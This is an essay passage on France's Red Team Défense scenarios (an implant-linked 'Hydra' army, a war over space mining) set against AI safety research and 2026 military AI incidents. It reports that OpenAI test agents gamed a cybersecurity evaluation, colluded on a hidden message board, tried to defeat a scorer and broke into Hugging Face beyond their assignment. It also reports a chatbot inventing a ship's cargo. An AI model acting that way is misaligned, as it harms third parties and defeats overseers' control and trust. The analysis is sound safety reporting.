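The third season, which the ministry and PSL presented at the Banque de France on 29 June 2023, returned to implants. In "Facing the Hydra", the whole population can have one, whereas the ministry developed NeTAM for soldiers. According to the summary of Red Team Défense's *Ces guerres qui nous attendent* (2024), the story runs from 2027 to 2045. In 2027 developers perfect the eshu, an implant that lets its wearer instantly absorb new knowledge and abilities in any field. Children are the first to receive these abilities. Real brain implants cannot do this, and 2027 is now only weeks away.

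The eshu differs from the usual science-fiction brain chip in two ways. Its effects are reversible, so a wearer can acquire a skill and later give it up. According to *Menaces du futur* (Ministère des Armées, 2023), the knowledge it provides also does not influence individual wills in any way. Anyone who fights for the Hydra has therefore chosen to, and an opponent could in principle persuade or deter them as it would other people.

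The implant comes into general use in some regions. Someone then realises that it can deliver military knowledge as easily as any other kind. Any willing person can load the skills needed at the time, so a civilian population can become an army at once. This army is called the Hydra, after the mythical creature that grew new heads when one was cut off. Later versions of the eshu also let wearers communicate instantly without a central hub, which makes collective action possible. The summaries call this communication "symbiotic". In the book's summary, the Hydra dominates the regions where it has established itself.

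French forces meet the Hydra during an operation abroad. One question that Université PSL's *A Final Season for Red Team Defense* draws from the story is how to fight an army whose soldiers have become interchangeable. An experienced pilot or sergeant is normally hard to replace because a successor needs years of training, but the Hydra can give the same skill to the next volunteer within moments. Killing its fighters would therefore reduce its numbers without making the rest any less competent. It also has no central hub, so there is no obvious headquarters to attack.

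The Hydra would still have weaknesses. A fighter who had learned to fly a helicopter through an implant would still need a helicopter, and a ten-year-old with a commando's knowledge would not have a commando's strength. If thousands of fighters loaded the same skill package, they would share its errors, and an enemy who obtained a copy could study how they were likely to behave. An enemy who altered the package before it spread could do more damage than a battle would. The summaries do not describe who writes the skills or how they reach the implants, which would be one of the most useful things for a defender to know.

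The claim that the eshu leaves the will untouched is also somewhat doubtful, at least as a description of how people would come to fight. Neighbours may expect someone who can shoot well to use that skill, and refusing would be hardest in regions where nearly everyone has the implant. The problem is even clearer with children, because volunteering does not make a child's consent adequate, and international law prohibits recruiting young children even if they volunteer. The claim is more doubtful still at the collective stage. The ministry's statement concerns the knowledge that an eshu provides, and a person in constant symbiotic contact with thousands of others might find it hard to tell a personal decision from a shared one.

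### Civilians who can become soldiers at once

The other question in PSL's list is how to protect a territory when the danger may come from the whole population, including children and the elderly, "connected as one". The laws of war allow attacks on combatants and forbid attacks on civilians, so they depend on being able to tell the two apart. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and soldiers must presume that a person is a civilian if they are in doubt.

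This test depends on what people do rather than what they know, so a retired sniper is a civilian. An eshu would not by itself make anyone a lawful target, and neither would a military skill that its owner had loaded but not used. The legal rule would remain largely workable after the invention, but soldiers would struggle to apply it.

Fighters can currently be identified by clues, since they tend to be adults of a certain age who have trained and who spend time with other fighters. The eshu implant makes most of these clues worthless. A baker could load the skills of a mortar crew, fire on a French position and delete the skills, all in one morning. Lawyers already argue about the status of people who farm by day and fight by night, a problem they call the revolving door. With the implant, anyone in the region could switch between civilian life and fighting several times a day, and deleting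 the skills would also destroy some of the evidence.

An older rule might cover part of the Hydra. When an invader approaches, inhabitants of unoccupied territory who spontaneously take up arms count as combatants, provided they carry their weapons openly and respect the laws of war. They may be attacked, but if captured they are prisoners of war and cannot be punished merely for fighting. The French soldiers in the story are operating abroad, so whether the rule applies depends on whether they came as invaders, and the public summaries do not say why they are there. Even if it applied, it would cover only the inhabitants who fight, and their neighbours would remain protected.

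The collective stage creates a harder case. Passing on a target's position for a particular attack can count as direct participation in hostilities. If the implants shared what their wearers saw, a pensioner looking out of a window might help to aim a mortar, perhaps without intending to or even knowing it. A French officer would then face a person who contributes to an attack without doing anything an observer could recognise as fighting.

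In such conditions an army would be tempted to treat every wearer as an enemy, and the phrase "connected as one" strengthens that temptation. But the 1977 protocol also provides that a civilian population remains civilian even when there are fighters among it. An army that obeyed this rule would sometimes have to hold fire and accept more losses, or withdraw from places it could not control without attacking civilians. The scenario is most useful if it gets officers to discuss that choice before the implant exists.

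### The Rush to Space

Season 3's other story runs from 2035 to 2075, past the programme's horizon of 2060. Industrial advances make space cheap to reach, and companies and states begin to mine the Moon and distant asteroids. According to the book's summary, the minerals become the main source of energy, and great powers come to depend on them. Two huge consortia backed by public agencies compete for them, first by sabotage and blocking each other's access, then in open conflict. The writers ask what would trigger a war in space.

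The summaries from PSL, the ministry and the publisher do not mention autonomous systems, but distance would make some autonomy hard to avoid. A radio signal takes little more than a second to reach the Moon, so an operator on Earth could steer a machine there despite the delay. A signal to the main asteroid belt takes about ten minutes at best, and the reply takes as long again. A mining robot under attack would have to respond by itself unless people were nearby, and its owners would only learn afterwards what it had done. They would then have to decide whether the damage came from sabotage, an accident or a machine's misjudgement, and their conclusion could determine whether a war followed.

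### After the third season

PSL called season 3 the final one. In 2021 Chiva had told deputies that after assessing this limited experiment, AID might extend it, start a different one or hire science-fiction writers inside the ministry. Other ministries had already expressed interest. By June 2023 Chiva had become head of defence procurement, the post that oversees AID, and Patrick Aufort ran the agency.

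The closing announcements did not include the promised assessment. In its text, PSL credits the programme with encouraging unconventional thinking and helping to guarantee the "operational superiority" of the armed forces, but names no project or decision to support such a large claim.

PSL and Équateurs published the season 3 book in 2024, after the presentations. It has 151 pages, including a chronology and a glossary. Its summary calls the two scenarios "terribly probable", although the organisers had built their method on refusing to assign probabilities. An officer who took part in the discussions would know this, but a member of the public who read the summary might reasonably conclude that the army expects a war against an implanted population.

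The approach also reached students at École polytechnique, the engineering school under the ministry's supervision. In *Scénario disruptif dans le domaine de l'ingénierie des systèmes de défense*, d'Ailhaud de Brisis, Bœuf and colleagues (2025) begin with the Red Team programme and its search for subjects that nobody had yet thought about. The five students worked on their scenario from September 2024 to May 2025. Another group, Blusseau-Bourcier, Fauzan and colleagues (2026), took up the exercise the following autumn and finished in May 2026. In a report with the same title, they set out to imagine which new technologies will influence the military world in fifteen years and what projects France should start now in response.

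A fifteen-year horizon is much closer than 2060 and falls at the edge of the gap in French planning that Fayet and Férey blamed for some readers' difficulty with the original scenarios. The students also have to propose solutions, which Red Team Défense left to the blue team.

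## How the fictions compare with AI safety and governance

The programme's last scenarios came out in June 2023, and AI has changed a great deal since then. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task. More than 100 experts contributed to the review, which is part of a series that governments commissioned at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The scenarios can reasonably be assessed against its list of risks, although most of the inventions in them are implants, missiles or plants and can be compared with AI only by analogy.

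### Misuse, malfunction and systemic risk

The safety report sorts the risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. ASIS International's summary, *2026 International Safety Report*, describes misuse as the intentional use of an AI system to cause harm or commit a crime. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* lists manipulation, cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks under this heading. Malfunctions include ordinary unreliability and loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. Systemic risks, such as disruption of the labour market or a decline in human autonomy, come from widespread use and can arise without an attacker or a fault.

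The scenarios cover misuse well. Hackers seize military equipment in Barbary Pirates 3.0, and Grande-City suffers a biological attack and a disinformation campaign at the same time. The scenarios also cover systemic risk well. Most safe spheres work as their makers intended and their members enjoy them, but together they leave a city's residents unable to agree on where the danger is. The identity chip in P-Nation has a similar effect on people who refuse it.

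Malfunction gets much less attention. According to the summaries, the danger in seven of the eight public plots comes from people: pirates, hackers, rival communities, a junta, rebels, an army of volunteers and two mining consortia. The exception is "An Ecosystem War", in which engineered organisms spread out of control, though a state may have released them on purpose. None of the summaries describes a machine that pursues its own aims, but they may omit subplots, and the secret scenarios may differ.

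The method probably explains much of this, because the organisers asked the writers to play the villains and accidents don't involve villains. Yet unreliability is the AI risk that armies meet most often. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, no combination of current methods eliminates failures such as fabricated information and flawed code. AI agents make this worse because they carry out long tasks with little supervision, which gives people less chance to step in before a failure does damage.

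### A break-in that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI started a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym with tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", data that proved it had succeeded. Some ended up attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the attack for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

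OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. An oversight in the test made some of the tasks impossible, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of other agents in a software store they all used and turned the store into a message board, where about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents could generate the flag for any task. They held back from submitting it because they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. They spent days trying to defeat this check, which, as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up. This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, where about 700 agents hoped to find clues about how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside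 their assignment. They joined because they thought the results would be useful to all of them and because they were inclined to help their peers.

The agents pursued a passing score, which OpenAI had given them an incentive to do, rather than an ultimate goal they had invented. They did so in ways nobody at the company had intended. Some also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which the pursuit of a high score alone does not explain.

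Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety-testing company Apollo Research, argued in Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) that the hack should make people take loss of control seriously, because it did real damage that nobody had intended, with no person involved in the agents' decisions. The agents clearly acted against their operators' intentions, but OpenAI may still have been able to stop them, since it ran the computers they were using. Many agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off access the next day. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. This suggests that the problem was more a failure to notice in time than an inability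 to shut the agents down.

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could remove confidential details. They also could not run the main model involved. What happened is therefore better established than why. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, an analysis by a security-policy institute, groups the case with incidents reported by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute in which models acted against real systems without authorisation.

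Two of the French scenarios would have helped a planner somewhat. "Facing the Hydra" describes a force that shares skills instantly and absorbs newcomers within moments, which is close to what happened on the message board. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined in. But the Hydra's members are people who have chosen to fight, so a planner who had studied them would begin by asking who had sent the agents and what that enemy wanted. "An Ecosystem War" is more useful because it shows that something people made for a purpose can become the threat. Its organisms, however, do not read a test's rules, divide up the work or discuss how to alter the records. Neither story would lead an officer to ask what the agents had been told to do and how their success was measured, though the answers explain the break-in.

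### French policy on autonomous weapons

France has said that it does not plan to build fully autonomous weapons. *Démythifier l'Intelligence Artificielle* (Geay, 2025) quotes the ministry's 2019 wording, which rules out systems "échappant totalement au contrôle humain" (entirely escaping human control) in defining and carrying out their mission. The study was written for the army's strategic studies centre and does not represent the army's official position.

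This excludes less than it might appear to. A hyperfortress that fired on incoming missiles by itself would be an autonomous weapon, but it would not be entirely outside human control, because its commanders would have defined the mission beforehand. France has a separate category for such cases, SALIA. Geay expands the acronym as lethal weapons systems "with appropriate human intervention". In a 2021 opinion, the defence ethics committee used it for lethal weapons systems "integrating autonomy". A system could fit the committee's wording, which describes only the machine, without the human intervention that Geay's wording requires.

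As of December 2026, no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force, although the UN secretary-general had called for a binding one by 2026. Governments discuss these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where France has backed banning systems that operate wholly outside human control and regulating the rest. The expert group there was asked only to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026. It works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. If governments decided to negotiate a treaty now, it would probably take years to write and ratify.

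The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, founded in May 2024, is building systems that include Pendragon, a robot unit, and Arcadia, a command-and-control system. Its deputy technical director, Alain Droniou, discusses both in *Un véritable changement de paradigme* (Thierry, 2026), an interview for the news site Numerama. The agency also works with the French AI company Mistral, best known for its language models, on tasks ranging from drafting arms contracts and planning naval missions to piloting Pendragon's robots.

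Arcadia may be harder to govern than Pendragon, although Pendragon looks more like science fiction. A rule on lethal autonomy applies readily to an armed robot, but a command system can influence whom an army attacks without firing anything, by affecting what the commander sees and which options come first. Geay describes an earlier French project, KEOS, which used explicit logical rules so that officers could easily follow its reasoning and check its advice. Forces in French Guiana tested it in 2020, but the ministry stopped it because of its cost and because the parties disagreed about doctrine.

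### A person in the loop in Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 tested systems of this kind on a large scale. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources, to identify priority targets and help choose the weapons. In a Bloomberg report quoted in Slashdot's *Iran War Provides a Large-Scale Test For AI-Assisted Warfare*, a US Central Command spokesman denied that the AI tools made targeting decisions and said they helped people "make smarter decisions faster".

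On the first day, a strike hit a primary school in Minab. Klare reports more than 170 deaths, mostly of students, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives an estimate of 120 children killed. Citing the Los Angeles Times, The Decoder identifies two central failures: people missed an intelligence analyst's note that the building was a school, and the relevant computer systems did not communicate with each other.

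How much of this to blame on AI is disputed. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) draws on press reports in which US officials blamed over-reliance on AI, along with outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. Palantir, the company behind Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The two failures that The Decoder describes would have been dangerous with paper files too, and better software might have found the missing note.

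But speed made them more dangerous. Newsweek reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one about every 86 seconds. Many teams can work at once, so each target could have received more than 86 seconds of attention, but any thorough check still had to be repeated a thousand times in a day. If Central Command's description is right, people made every decision, and the strike would have met a rule that only required a human decision. Such a rule also needs to guarantee that people have the time and information to say no.

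Geay warns French officers about a related danger, the *effet falaise* or cliff effect, in which commanders come to depend on AI predictions and autonomous weapons, leaving soldiers exposed if the systems malfunction. She recommends that people keep training to fight without them. This is sound advice for failures that everyone can see, such as a system jamming or shutting down, but it offers less protection when a system keeps running and gives a wrong answer.

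### Persuasion and invented facts

The safe spheres manipulate people by changing what they see and hear, while recent research has concentrated on AI-generated arguments. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with almost 77,000 adults in Britain, covering 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after talking with a model instructed to persuade them, and the researchers compared them with people who had not had the conversation.

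The most persuasive combination of methods moved opinion by 15.9 points on a 100-point scale, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. Adapting the arguments to the individual added less than a point. Most of the gain came from training the models for persuasion and prompting them to fill their answers with facts and evidence. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

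These results support the scenario's general worry but not its mechanism. The spheres depend on giving each community its own reality, whereas in the experiments, packing a conversation with claims worked on almost anyone. Paid participants in one short conversation are a poor model for twenty years inside a sphere, and personalisation may matter more over decades or when it affects perception. Still, a government preparing for the 2030s should worry at least as much about a persuasive chatbot as about doctored glasses. It should also expect some unplanned falsehoods, since a company that trains a model to be convincing could make it inaccurate without intending to.

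An army can deceive itself in much the same way. In spring 2026, US forces in the Middle East prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because an intelligence report indicated that it was carrying components related to nuclear weapons. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relays CNN's account, which came from four anonymous sources. Officials called off the operation after finding that a chatbot used by an analyst had misidentified the material on board. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". Lesage (2026) writes in *Un rapport de renseignement écrit avec une IA* that the AI invented the cargo. CNN did not specify what the ship was carrying, so it is hard to tell whether the chatbot mislabelled a real shipment or made one up.

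The accounts do not mention an enemy deceiving anyone. In the note on the safe spheres, Micheletti had warned that an adversary might corrupt the data behind an army's AI. The usual precautions against this, securing the data and looking for tampering, would not have caught an error that the chatbot produced by itself. Tracing each important claim back to a source that a person can inspect does help, and somebody seems to have done that before the boarding. An enemy's forgery also usually serves a purpose, which gives analysts a reason to suspect it, whereas a chatbot's mistake can favour any outcome, including a war that neither side wants.

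### A lever or a pilot

Geay, writing in March 2025, before these incidents, disputes the popular image of AI. She describes AI as a set of algorithms that imitates parts of human reasoning but has no intentions of its own. In her view, scenarios in which machines dominate people are a projection of human fears, encouraged by science fiction and by technology companies that benefit from appearing to be responsible guardians. She argues that an army should use AI as "un levier, non un pilote" (a lever, not a pilot). She still takes some risks seriously, including corrupted data, dependence on private suppliers and disinformation, and warns that AI without adequate supervision can go wrong in unexpected ways.

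Her suspicion of companies' motives is reasonable, but it does not account for the Hugging Face case, which embarrassed the company concerned. The agents made plans, assigned work and broke into another company's servers, and a defender would have had to respond in the same way whether or not they had intentions in the full human sense. The image of the lever is good advice about how commanders should use AI, but by July 2026 it no longer accurately described what agents could do.

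There is still a strong case for the programme's emphasis on human enemies. A human adversary has interests and adapts to what the other side does, so planners can try to predict, deter or bargain with it. A story with a place, a deadline and an opponent also gives officers specific decisions to make, while a general warning that AI may misbehave does not help them choose what to buy or whom to train. People were also responsible for the recent failures, because they built a test with impossible tasks, missed the warning signs and overlooked an analyst's note. Geay quotes General Pierre Schill, the head of the French army, as saying that an army that neglects AI is certain to fall behind.

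From an AI safety perspective, this emphasis leaves out failures of an army's own systems. Deterrence cannot prevent failures in a system that is not hostile to its owner, and such a system may already have legitimate access to the network. Copies of one model are also likely to share its faults. If a command system gave one headquarters bad advice, every other headquarters using it might get the same advice on the same day, with no independent opinion to expose the mistake.

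The safety researchers have the stronger case on the choice of subjects, because the French ministry is now acquiring systems that can fail in this way. But the planners are right about what makes a scenario useful, and the programme's method could serve both purposes. The false cargo report already involves a ship, a rival power and very little time to decide. A red team could give it to officers without telling them that there was no enemy plot to find.
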